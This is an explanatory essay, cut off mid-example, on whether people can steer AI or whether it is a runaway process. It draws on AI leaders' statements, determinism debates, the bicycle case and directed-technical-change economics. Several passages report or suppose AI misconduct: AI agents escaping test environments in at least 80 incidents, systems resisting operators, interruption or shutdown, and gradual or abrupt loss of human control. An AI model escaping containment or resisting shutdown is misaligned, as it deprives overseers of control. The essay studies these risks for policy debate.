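# Can people steer AI, or is it a runaway process?

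## What it would mean to steer AI, or for it to run away

Artificial intelligence (AI) means building computer systems that do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, planning or proving theorems. People who study its effects disagree about how far anyone can direct it. Some see a social and economic transition, comparable to electrification, whose course depends on what companies, governments and voters decide. Others see a runaway process, meaning one that the people it affects cannot stop or redirect in time, even when most of them want to. Steering a technology means deliberately changing whether, how fast or in what form it develops, or who gains from it, compared with what would otherwise have happened. By these definitions, a technology could be both steered and runaway if a handful of people directed it and everyone else was powerless to redirect it.

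Most of the dispute concerns frontier AI models, the most capable broad-ability systems of their day, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models. Such a model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developer runs it on vast amounts of text and on practice problems, and a training program adjusts the numbers to improve the outputs. Engineers don't write the resulting abilities by hand, and are sometimes surprised by them. An AI agent is a model with tools and a goal. It can run programs, browse the web or send messages, then check the results and choose its next step, often for hours with little supervision. *Who's in charge here?* (Simon, 2026) quotes Amit Goldenberg of Harvard Business School, who described a range from a plain tool like autocorrect to a full agent with a name and a personality.

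Many economists class AI as a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, spreads across most of the economy and improves for decades. That makes AI harder to steer, because a rule about AI in hospitals doesn't cover AI in banks or armies.

### The exchange of November 2026

Within eight days in November 2026, three of the industry's most senior figures described what losing control of AI would involve. On 18 November, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told a New York Times summit that giving AI control of the future was a "terrible idea". According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), he thought it could happen by accident or by design, and said that people in Silicon Valley increasingly expect or even advocate it.

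On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, responded to news that an Anthropic employee had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Wang thought it unlikely that humanity could control AI capable of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

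*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), a story in the news outlet Axios, described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI that far surpasses human intelligence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded on 25 November, calling it absurd to attribute such a view to him. He distinguished AI that governs society, which he rejects, from AI that completes a task from beginning to end. His examples of such tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

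All three want people to stay in charge, but they address different issues. EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* (2026) distinguishes between whether people choose to keep authority, whether they can exercise it, and where the boundary lies between delegated tasks and political power.

Altman was talking about whether people are willing to keep control of AI, which can't be taken for granted. Mills reports the argument for giving it up: if AI becomes better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to insist on staying in charge. Supporters of this view point to self-driving cars, saying that if the cars are statistically safer, people should drive less. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Altman's reply that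 a cure for cancer in exchange for all agency and control is "a terrible sales pitch".

Wang worried that a society might want to keep control of AI and still be unable to. He nevertheless believed a good outcome was possible if companies left what he called the "default path", and he criticised the industry's "lazy thinking" in treating superintelligence as inevitable. The AI researcher Yann LeCun doubts the premise because current systems still fail at many routine tasks that children handle. If LeCun is right, Wang's danger is further off, but Altman's remains, because people can just as easily hand authority to a mediocre system.

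Amodei's boundary is hard to hold because it permits AI to write software from start to finish, and that software may be the next AI model. Amodei conceded this when he said that "we may want limits" on self-improvement, as quoted in The Straits Times, but he didn't say where those limits should be. Another difficulty is that many delegations to AI, each small and sensible, can add up to something nobody agreed to. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz remarks in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) that AI systems will of course hold some decision-making power, since his own coding assistant already does.

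All three men also lead work on the products in question, and Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control" to position themselves commercially and politically. He had called for slower development in September, and Altman had agreed, but Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both kept releasing advanced models. The three men's statements are better evidence of how AI leaders frame the problem than of what their companies will do.

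### What can be steered, and what steering takes

There are four things about a technology that people might steer, and AI offers a live example of each:

- **Whether anyone builds it.** Mowshowitz thinks the least bad alternative to letting AI take charge is not to build superintelligent AI in the first place.
- **How fast it advances.** Altman endorsed Amodei's call with the words "we need to pace the frontier".
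- **What form it takes.** Microsoft is drafting a code that would forbid AI systems to resist interruption or shutdown, EconoTimes reports.
- **Who benefits.** OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* argues that a future with widely distributed power is safer.

Success with one of these does not guarantee success with the others. A government that cannot control whether frontier models exist can still tax the profits from them or require an off switch in products sold domestically. Two people who disagree about whether people can steer AI may both be right about their own examples, if one cites such a rule and the other cites the failure to slow the laboratories.

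Steering any of the four takes knowledge of the technology's effects, a lever that works, and an actor able to use the lever in time. A strategy from RAND, an American policy research organisation, illustrates the first two. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that RAND recommends the United States invest in gaining visibility into the computing power behind AI systems (knowledge) and in building technology to verify possible agreements (a lever). This suggests that the government does not yet have enough of either.

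California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is an example of an actor. In November he said he wanted a court to make OpenAI stop its agents from escaping their test environments, according to EconoTimes. He had the knowledge and a plausible lever, but he moved after at least 80 incidents. Whether that was "in time" depends on how harmful the next incident might have been. Congress has a much stronger lever and has hardly used it. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes federal legislation as largely stalled, though the Democrats' takeover of both chambers in January could change that.

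People can influence a technology without steering it. The social scientist Sandra González-Bailón argues in *The Hardest Part Is Always People* (2026) that inventors propel a technology but human behaviour, "messy, unpredictable, and resistant to neat explanations", shapes where it ends up. This is a claim about social shaping, the idea that interests, institutions and choices settle what form a technology takes and what it does. It could be true of a technology that nobody steers, just as thousands of drivers shape a traffic jam that none of them chose. González-Bailón recognises this difference between shaping and steering, and adds that information systems serve society only if people assert authority over how priorities are set.

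### Four senses of "runaway"

People who call AI a runaway process may be making any of four claims, which differ about where steering fails.

*Technology follows its own logic, and society adapts to it.* This view is called technological determinism. If it is correct, attempts to steer AI fail, because much the same systems appear whoever is in charge. A builder at a large AI company told Teslo that superintelligence is something "we cannot stop at this point" (*Handing over humanity*, 2026). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in a lecture that people in the industry share an intuition that control by AI is inevitable, though they do not necessarily think it good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). A shared intuition is weak evidence of inevitability, particularly among people whose own work would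 make it come true.

Determinism could be true even if nobody were racing or hurrying to build AI. A single world laboratory with no rivals and a century to spare might find that only one design for advanced AI works. People could then remain fully in charge of how the AI was used, even though they had no choice about its form.

*Competition leaves no one free to stop.* In this case people have working means of control, but anyone who uses them alone loses ground to a rival. Altman alluded to this at the New York summit when he asked how to keep people in control given the pressure on his company and what other companies might try, according to the text in *Сем Альтман застерігає від майбутнього, де штучний інтелект, а не люди, керуватиме* (Сизов, 2026). Mowshowitz quotes Teslo as saying that some builders of AI want an external force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their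 own. Their wish counts against determinism, since it makes sense only if an external force could stop them. Competition can also trap people when nothing else has gone wrong. Two countries might each understand their AI perfectly, have years to deliberate and keep every system obedient, and still go on building because the other does.

*Change outpaces response.* Someone is able and free to act, but acts too late. *The Silent Consensus* (2026), the published version of Ball's lecture, describes an urgent effort to repair flaws that AI systems had found in the core infrastructure of the internet. Ball expects further emergencies to overlap with it, and much of AI policy to emerge amid the clamour. *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* (Kanchwala, 2026) relates Wang's fear that AI could carry out research faster than people can understand or monitor it, in which case they would lack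 knowledge as well as time. Even a company with no competitors could release a product whose effects spread within weeks, in a country whose legislature needs two years to pass a law.

*People gradually lose control, or it passes to the AI systems themselves.* In this case, nobody is left to steer. *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* (Marshall, 2026) warns that key decisions across global society could move from humans to machines. That might happen abruptly, if a system resisted its operators, or deliberately, if people gave AI systems authority over society's direction. It might also happen with no decisive moment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Speed and rivalry can make this worse, but it does not depend on them. A country with no competitors could spend fifty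 years letting software advise its judges, doctors and ministers, each time because the advice was good, until nobody was left who could check it.

Remedies differ accordingly. A treaty between rivals answers the problem of competition and does nothing for the country with the excellent software.

### Who steers, and whether it matters

Company executives steer AI when they decide to hold a model back, but this does not mean that the public can steer it. According to EconoTimes, the AI scholar Gary Marcus objects that ordinary people have little say over which potentially dangerous products companies release. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) writes of the attempt to build machines that replace people: "No one voted for this". Lovely predicts that people would not vote for it if given the chance.

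The companies have acknowledged the gap for years. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI proposed that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that it did not know how to design the mechanism. In a November 2026 post, Amodei similarly called for society, governments, companies and individuals all to take part in decisions about automation, with no single body deciding, according to 凤凰网's *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026). More modestly, Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the AI platform Hugging Face, told the panel that Simon covered that members of the public should be able to report faults in AI models, so that evaluation is not left to some twenty approved organisations. This would give the public knowledge about the models, but not yet a way to steer them.

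Loss of control is also different from harm. Nobody steers how English changes, and the changes do little damage, while AI under perfect control can do a great deal. Jeff Dunn of the Digital Trust Council pointed out on the same panel that a tool for curing diseases can also create bioweapons. Teslo's builder accepted the runaway claim but still thought the result could be tolerable. He expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently, and his greater fear was that everyone might die. Amodei's objection to AI rule would apply even to a wise and kind machine government, because he holds that society should never trade away "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security.

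### The two arguments

The steering view has a compact statement in an essay Amodei published on 30 November, where he wrote that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and by the societies that govern it. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. They trace the runaway picture to the science fiction of the 1990s and call it a scandal that it still shapes debate. An idea can come from fiction and be true, however, so the steering view needs support of its own. In its strongest form it runs as follows:

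1. Interests, prices and institutions settle much of what a technology becomes.
2. Societies have deliberately changed the course of powerful technologies before, and have sometimes held one back.
3. AI changes society mainly as people adopt it, and adoption is slow enough for them to see the effects and respond.
4. Rival companies and states can agree on limits and check that the others keep them.
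5. People will retain enough authority and understanding to use the levers they have.
6. Therefore people can steer AI.

The runaway argument starts from the position of a single developer:

1. Several developers can reach the next advance, so one that abstains merely leaves it to another.
2. Each gains by moving first, and no authority can hold all of them to an agreement.
3. AI systems do a growing share of the research behind their successors, so capabilities will advance faster than institutions can respond.
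4. Meanwhile people and organisations pass more decisions to AI, and taking those decisions back becomes too costly or impossible.
5. Therefore the people AI affects cannot stop or redirect it in time.

The sharpest factual disagreement is over speed. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, said he had "never seen such a gap" between what a technology can do and what is in use. His remark, quoted at the top of Stanford HAI's *AI's Future Is Still a Choice*, favours the steering side's third premise. Anthropic told investors that each new version of Claude directly accelerates development of the next, which favours the runaway side's third premise. Both statements can be accurate, because Brynjolfsson was talking about the use of AI and Anthropic about its development.

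The arguments also differ in how they can fail. Competition, speed or the slow transfer of decisions might each be enough to support the runaway argument, so refuting one doesn't refute the others. But its conclusion is strong, because it denies that people can redirect AI in any of the four respects. The steering argument has more premises to defend, but its conclusion is much weaker, and a deliberate change in one respect would be enough to establish it. Even if it were proved that nobody can slow the frontier, governments might still be able to decide what AI products may do and who shares in the proceeds.

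## Whether technology follows a path of its own

Technological determinists reject the first premise of the steering argument, that interests, prices and institutions determine much of what a technology becomes. They make one claim about the order in which inventions appear and another about how inventions affect society, and one can be true without the other. Engineers may have had to master steam before they could build power stations, but it doesn't follow that either technology determines a country's form of government.

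### The determinists' own texts

The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, kept the two claims separate. He took up Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist. On the order of invention, he believed that societies that pursue productive technology at all move along "one and only one grand avenue of advance", from the hand-mill to steam, then to electricity and nuclear power.

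Heilbroner offered three pieces of evidence that technology develops in a fixed order. Inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time. Technology makes no great leaps; nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500, for example. And scientists can predict in general terms what will be possible 25 or even 50 years ahead. Heilbroner admitted that this was far from proof, but he saw two reasons to expect a fixed order: inventors are limited by the knowledge of their age and by its manufacturing skill. Hero of Alexandria built a steam-driven toy in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needs iron cylinders cast accurately enough to fit a piston, which James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to get. It also needs other industries that can supply its parts and use its power.

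Heilbroner was more careful about the social effects. A factory needs workers who arrive when the machinery starts, and managers to supervise them. But the Soviet Union ran much the same factories as the United States without capitalists, so he thought Marx should have named the "industrial manager" rather than the capitalist. He expected the computer to bring "the technician and the bureaucrat", whoever was in power. He called his position "soft determinism", a phrase from William James. He also conceded that rewards and government policy affect where technology advances. Making machines from interchangeable parts, for example, began in France and England but did not catch on there, because it lacked government interest or a market. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive.

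Heilbroner concluded that technological determinism belongs to a particular period, when markets and science had unleashed technical change but "the agencies for the control or guidance of technology" were still rudimentary. On this account, a society may stop experiencing technology as an outside force if it builds such agencies.

In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) was less interested in the order of inventions. He wrote that even if invention stopped for good, people would still face the problem of what technology means in human life. He described several ways people lose control of technology while still making all the decisions. One is drift, as the unintended effects of many technologies pile up. Another is what he called the technological imperative, in which people have to rebuild a technology's surroundings for it to work. Airliners require runways,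 fuel depots and air traffic control. A third is "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to the means they have. A school that buys marking software, for example, may come to value whatever the software can mark.

These claims differ greatly, and in the 1990s the political scientist Bruce Bimber asked which of them count as determinism. The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?*, a blogger's review of a 1994 essay collection, summarises his three categories. On a normative account, a society prizes efficiency so highly that it stops judging technology by any other standard. On a nomological (law-like) account, the laws of nature and the existing stock of technology permit only one future, whatever people want. On the third account, technology has consequences that nobody intended or can control.

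Bimber accepted only the nomological account as determinism. He rejected the account based on norms because people can change their norms, and the one based on unintended consequences because these show poor foresight, which is compatible with many possible futures. He then concluded that any theory of history strict enough to count as determinism would be implausible. This seriously weakens the idea that technology advances along a single path, at least if that path is supposed to include social life. It barely affects Winner's worry, because a public that has drifted into dependence on a technology may be unable to redirect it even though no law of nature prevents it from doing so.

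### What simultaneous invention proves

Simultaneous invention is still the determinists' favourite evidence. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, give several examples in *The future of AI is already written*. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process still used to produce the world's aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. Barnett and his co-founders also quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought discoveries made only once were the exceptions that needed explaining.

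The argument from these cases to a fixed future has five steps:

1. Inventors who know nothing of each other often produce the same invention at nearly the same time.
2. The likeliest explanation is that the necessary knowledge, materials and skills had recently become available.
3. Therefore, if one inventor had given up, someone else would have produced the invention at about that time.
4. Therefore no society can prevent an invention once its prerequisites exist.
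5. Therefore the invention's form and uses were also settled in advance.

Different people have come up with the same invention at about the same time, although Heilbroner admitted that "simultaneity" is an impressionistic concept. Historians are also more likely to write about these cases than about an idea that sat unused for fifty years.

The explanation by prerequisites is also sound, as long as the prerequisites include social ones. Hall and Héroult both worked in countries where electricity was getting cheaper, manufacturers wanted light metal and patents rewarded whoever came first. The journalist Garrison Lovely gives an example from AI in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025). The computing power needed to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, existed more than a decade before OpenAI used it, but people "didn't know whether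 it was worth doing". Barnett and colleagues give a much shorter delay for GPT-4. They estimate that enough computing power became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. Both examples can be right, because by 2020 developers had seen that larger models worked better and so had a reason to use new computing power as soon as they could get it. The delay between a technology becoming possible and someone building it depends partly on whether people believe it will be worthwhile, and in AI that belief is now very strong.

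The argument is weaker when applied to a whole society than to one inventor. Suppose 20 teams work independently on an invention, and each has a 10% chance of success in any year. The chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If one team gives up, the chance falls only to 86%. If 18 give up, it falls to 19%, and the expected wait rises from just over one year to more than five. If all of them give up, the invention doesn't appear. Simultaneous discoveries are good evidence that many people were trying, and therefore that one of them giving up makes little difference, but they don't show what would happen if a law, a treaty or a loss of funding affected every team at once.

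The argument is weakest in its step to the form and use of technology. In a footnote, Heilbroner quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 fundamentally different ways to fly and four ways to make uranium explosive. Gilfillan wanted to show that inventions arrive in clusters and therefore have common causes. But his count also means that a society determined to fly had 21 ways to do it.

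Barnett and colleagues also cite evidence from civilisations that developed apart. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, the number zero, currency and standing armies. The resemblance holds for broad functions. Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on small clay animals, but nobody there used carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them. Similarly, Hero's steam device was not used to power mills. Barnett and his co-founders treat some differences, such as writing on clay in Mesopotamia and on bamboo in China, as local detail. With AI, such details would include whether operators can switch a system off and who owns it.

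### The bicycle, and what it leaves unexplained

The classic study of how a technology gets its form is *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, by the sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984). It examines the bicycle through its "relevant social groups", meaning sets of people who attach the same meaning to an object. For the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling altogether.

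These groups saw the machine differently. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a bigger wheel meant more speed, which appealed to well-off young men who rode for sport. For women it was unsafe and, by the standards of the day, indecent. *The Social Construction*, a set of university teaching notes, says women had until then been restricted to tricycles, and attributes some features of the modern bicycle to makers' interest in women as customers. Pinch and Bijker call this variety of meanings "interpretative flexibility". Each group's complaint pointed designers in a different direction.

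The makers of the air-filled tyre offered it as a cure for vibration, which was worse on bicycles with low wheels. Sporting riders didn't mind vibration and found the tyre ridiculous. Then bicycles with air tyres began winning races, and the same riders adopted the tyre because it was fast. Pinch and Bijker use the term "closure" for the point when groups stop disagreeing and one design becomes simply "the bicycle". They say the modern safety bicycle took 19 years to emerge, from 1879 to 1898.

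Social constructivists hold that whatever design a technology ends up with, "it could have been different", as Klein and Kleinman write in *The Social Construction of Technology*. Constructivists have used case studies to argue against determinists. Brey's *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* reports their criticism that Winner and others assumed a view of technological change that does not fit the evidence.

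*The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, a later study of the same industry, objects that Pinch and Bijker's method separates a technology's development from the wider society and is vague about who the relevant groups are. Pinch and Bijker can explain why bicycles ended up with low wheels and air tyres, but they don't explain why industrial societies everywhere acquired faster and cheaper personal transport. Social groups decided that speed mattered, but the air tyre prevailed because it was faster in races, and reinterpretation could not have made a slower tyre win.

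Two historians in the 1994 collection tried to say when each view works, according to The Frailest Thing. Thomas Misa thought it depended on the scale of what historians study. In his view, determinist claims fail when historians examine single firms or inventors, but large trends are invisible at that level. Thomas Hughes thought it depended on the technological system's age. People can easily shape a young system, but a mature one has "momentum" because many organisations and much equipment depend on it.

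### Competition as the mechanism

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe combined these insights and added a mechanism, which most determinists had lacked. He observed that scholars mostly use "technological determinism" as a term of abuse, and proposed treating it as a family of claims that put more weight than usual on technology's autonomy (how far it develops outside anyone's deliberate control) and on its power to shape society. Claims in the family can differ on both counts. For example, someone may make a modest claim about autonomy and a strong one about social effects, holding that governments choose which weapons to develop and that those weapons then transform politics in ways nobody chose.

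Philosophers now often use a simpler scale for technological determinism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), which cites Dafoe for the concept, distinguishes a strong form from a weak one. In the strong form, technology's internal logic dictates social change. In the weak form, society also influences technology, but technical momentum has more influence.

Dafoe argued that determinists and their critics can both be right under different conditions, of which the most important is the scale of analysis. His explanation, which he called military–economic adaptationism, resembles natural selection:

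1. Societies differ in the technologies they adopt and in how they organise themselves to use them. Culture, politics and luck account for many of the differences.
2. Some combinations produce more wealth or military power than others.
3. Societies with the stronger combinations conquer or outgrow their rivals, or frighten them into copying.
4. Over time the surviving societies come to resemble one another, whether or not anybody wanted that result.

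The outcome can be predictable even if machines have no will of their own and everyone chooses freely, because some choices don't last. Japan's Tokugawa rulers, who faced few foreign threats, let firearms stagnate for more than two centuries. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army and navy. Someone studying Japan in 1750 would have concluded that it could choose its own weapons, and only a comparison over a longer period, such as 1600 to 1900, would have shown that it could not.

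The mechanism depends on the strength of competition, so a society has more room for choice if its rivals are distant or weak, if a technology takes generations to pay off, or if several designs perform about equally well and competition favors none of them. Competitors can also sometimes change the rules under which they compete, so much depends on whether they can reach agreements. Dafoe treated military and economic competition as one case of a broader selection process that could also accommodate moderate versions of the social-shaping view, since laws and customers select technologies too.

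So people have the most choice when a single country decides, over years or a few decades, what form a technology takes and who gains from it, and the least when the whole world decides, over a century, whether a hugely useful capability will exist at all. But these timescales come from a past in which conquest and economic decline were usually slow. If AI gave its owner a decisive advantage within months, a country that went without it would suffer for it much sooner, and might have less time to choose than Japan did.

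The military historian Alex Roland leaves more to human decision. He says technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička uses this image to argue that people exercise agency both when they invent a technology and when they adopt it. He complains that recent accounts of gradual AI catastrophe include the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the resistance that might slow or reverse the process. This is a fair criticism of forecasts that extend a trend as though nobody would object. It is a weaker reply to Dafoe, who can accept that people choose whether to adopt a technology but point out that those who decline may later have to deal with those who adopted it.

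### Is AI's future already written?

Barnett and colleagues claim that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever it chooses now. They compare civilisation to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the valley below. They think AI that fully replaces human workers is one of the technologies that will arrive regardless.

A version of Dafoe's mechanism supports this better than their argument from simultaneous invention. They acknowledge that governments have restrained nuclear power and human cloning, but argue that nuclear power had substitutes, such as coal and gas, and that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. They propose as a general rule that prevention fails when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic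 or military advantages". AI would qualify, because in principle machines can perform any task, and a nation that declined to use them would fall behind. AI that only assists people would also lose out to AI that replaces them, because a worker with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with no workers.

The rule is plausible, but it supports a weaker claim than the essay's title. Barnett and his co-founders concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". Both are ways of steering a technology. They also describe the timing as a real choice between hastening automation themselves and waiting for others to do it. They set aside the absence of cloning as a counterexample because only about one human generation has passed since it became feasible. But if every successful restraint counts as a delay that hasn't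 ended yet, no evidence could count against the theory.

The cleaning example also leaves out a choice about what form automation takes. Washing machines and dishwashers took over much of the housework that machines now do, and they are neither hand tools for servants nor robots that imitate servants. "Full automation" could likewise describe economies with very different owners, safeguards and laws. *Human agency at stake*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that automation is inevitable but treats the loss of human agency as a separate question. In a direct reply to Mechanize, Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, argues that "differential" technology development is achievable. This means speeding up some technologies relative to others so that the more helpful ones arrive first.

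Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a Silicon Valley movement, makes a grander claim about "technocapital", the combined force of technology and markets. Lovely quotes its manifesto: "This engine cannot be stopped." The movement's supporters trace this inevitability to the second law of thermodynamics, by which the entropy (roughly, disorder) of an isolated system never decreases. They reason that nature favours whatever captures and uses more energy, and that intelligent civilisations do this well. But the second law held for billions of years before anyone built a computer and would still hold in a world that banned advanced AI, so it can't be used to predict whether a government will license a data centre. The movement's remaining claim is that markets select powerful technologies, which Dafoe states more carefully.

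Lovely published his essay in July 2025, less than three months before Mechanize's, so he was responding to e/acc and Sam Altman rather than to Mechanize. In 2019 Altman had told the New York Times that "technology happens because it is possible", a paraphrase of Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Lovely answers that the United States built the bomb in the mistaken belief that Germany was ahead. The historian Philip Zelikow is unsure when, "or possibly even if", anyone would have built one otherwise. This is good evidence against Altman's claim, since the bomb did not get built just because it was possible. It is less reassuring about competition, because an imaginary German lead had the same effect as a real one, and several other countries wanted the bomb once it existed.

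Lovely and the Mechanize founders disagree less than they seem to. Lovely accepts that nobody can rule out people eventually creating human-level AI over many millennia, but he insists that it matters whether it takes five, 20 or 100 years. The founders accept that people can affect the timing. They and Lovely disagree mainly about whether delay is desirable. The founders expect automation to bring medical cures and abundance, so they see waiting as a loss, while Lovely thinks haste could be fatal.

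The strong case for inevitability holds only if AI brings a large and rapid advantage, no authority can restrain all the builders together, and the possible versions of advanced AI are so alike that choosing between them hardly matters. Barnett and his co-founders argue at length for the first condition and give historical examples for the second, such as America's failed attempt in the 1990s to restrict strong encryption. They support the third with little more than the observation that successful designs tend to converge, and the history of the bicycle counts against it.

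Lovely's argument depends on collective restraint being feasible. He has good reason to think AI is easier to restrain than encryption, which anyone could copy over the internet. Training an advanced model takes enormous supercomputers, and a handful of companies dominate the supply of chips, so governments could set rules that applied only to developers able to spend more than $100 million on a single training run. That threshold would catch fewer of the dangerous systems as chips and methods improved, but for now it would cover most of the teams that matter.

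The weak point in his case is whether governments will be willing to do this. Lovely is right that they "aren't subject to the same financial pressures" as companies, but they are subject to military pressure, which is half of Dafoe's mechanism. Lovely recognises the danger of disarming alone and proposes treaties, so his hopes of slowing AI down depend on rivals keeping them. Influencing AI's form is easier, because a country can require safer designs by itself, provided they perform about as well as the alternatives. If they perform much worse, its companies face what Lovely calls a "safety tax", and competition starts to discourage the safer designs.

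## Whether incentives and early choices change what gets invented

How well a safer design performs against its rivals depends partly on how much research people have put into it. According to the economic theory of directed technical change, prices, market size and policy determine which kinds of innovation people pursue. If the theory is right, a government can change what people invent by changing which inventions are profitable, without banning anything.

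### How profit directs invention

The standard version of the theory comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*. His model works for any two inputs to production. Take skilled workers, of whom there are H, and unskilled workers, of whom there are L. Each group makes its own good with its own machines. Skilled workers might use design software, for example, and unskilled workers conveyor belts. An inventor has to choose which group to serve, and compares the profits:

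1. Firms that make the skilled good buy more of a machine when their good sells for a higher price, p_H, and when more workers can use the machine. Sales of each machine are proportional to p_H^(1/β) × H, where β is the share of the good's revenue that goes to workers.
2. Buyers in both markets are equally sensitive to the price of machines, so a patent holder charges the same markup in either market and earns the same profit on each machine.
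3. Total profit therefore depends on the number sold. This is proportional to p_H^(1/β) × H for a skilled worker's machine and p_L^(1/β) × L for an unskilled worker's machine.
4. Dividing one by the other gives the relative reward for inventing something for skilled workers:

(p_H/p_L)^(1/β) × (H/L)

Acemoglu calls the part with prices the price effect. Inventors prefer to make machines for producers whose goods are expensive, and goods made by scarce workers tend to be expensive. The other part, H/L, is the market-size effect. Inventors can sell more copies of a machine that more people can use.

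The two effects work in opposite directions when one group grows. Suppose the number of skilled workers doubles and β is one half. The market-size part doubles, but skilled workers now produce more, so the relative price of their good falls. If that price falls by 20%, the reward for serving them rises by 28%, because 2 × 0.8² = 1.28. If it falls by 40%, the reward drops by 28%, because 2 × 0.6² = 0.72.

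How far the price falls depends on how easily the economy can replace one group's work with the other's, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. Inventors favour plentiful workers if this is above 1, because market size then matters more than price, and scarce workers if it is below 1, because price matters more. Acemoglu used this to explain why the pay of American college graduates rose relative to everyone else's from about 1980. Their supply had grown quickly in the 1970s, which should have lowered their pay. He argued that the extra graduates created a bigger market for technologies that suited them. In the simplest version of the model, an elasticity above 2 is enough for a larger supply of graduates to raise their relative pay in the long run.

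A government can change relative prices with a tax or subsidy, or enlarge the market for a new vaccine by promising to buy it. But the theory only covers choices among inventions that are within reach, and no prize offered in 1500 would have produced a power station.

### A test on cars

In *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change* (2016), Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tested the theory on the car industry. They counted "dirty" patents, for internal combustion engines, and "clean" ones, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, across 80 countries over several decades. To leave out trivial inventions, they focused on those that inventors thought worth patenting in America, Europe and Japan. The sample included about 3,400 companies and individual inventors, and dirty patents outnumbered clean ones by almost three to one.

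Aghion and colleagues tested whether carmakers that faced larger rises in fuel prices changed what they invented. They compared firms because many other things changed in the same years, so a simple comparison of fuel prices and patents over time would prove little. Fuel prices differ between countries, largely because of tax, and carmakers depend on different countries for their sales. A firm that sells mostly in Italy faces higher fuel prices than one that sells mostly in the United States. The researchers estimated each firm's exposure from where it had sought patents in the past.

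Fuel prices changed what firms invented. When the price facing a firm was 10% higher, it produced about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones.

Firms with many dirty patents also tended to produce more of them, and the same was true of clean patents. Inventions by others nearby had a similar influence. Aghion and colleagues call this path dependence. It slows the shift to clean technology at first, because most of the accumulated knowledge is about petrol engines, but later it helps, because each clean invention makes the next more likely. In their simulations, a fuel price about 40% above its 2005 level let clean knowledge overtake dirty knowledge in roughly 15 years.

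This is good evidence for the steering argument's first premise, that interests, prices and institutions determine much of what a technology becomes. It also weakens the idea that only a worldwide agreement can change a technology's direction, since each government had some influence over any carmaker that sold in its territory. But the carmakers were changing how cars work, and nobody was asking them to stop making cars. Fifteen years is also a long time in AI. OpenAI took about seven years to go from GPT-2 to systems that do research.

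### How an early lead becomes permanent

Path dependence can end in lock-in, where past adoption makes switching to an alternative too difficult, even if the alternative is better. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how this can happen even when everyone chooses sensibly.

Suppose technologies A and B compete for customers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the customers, group R, value A at 10 and B at 8. The other half, group S, value A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value for everyone, perhaps because its makers learn from experience or because users can exchange files.

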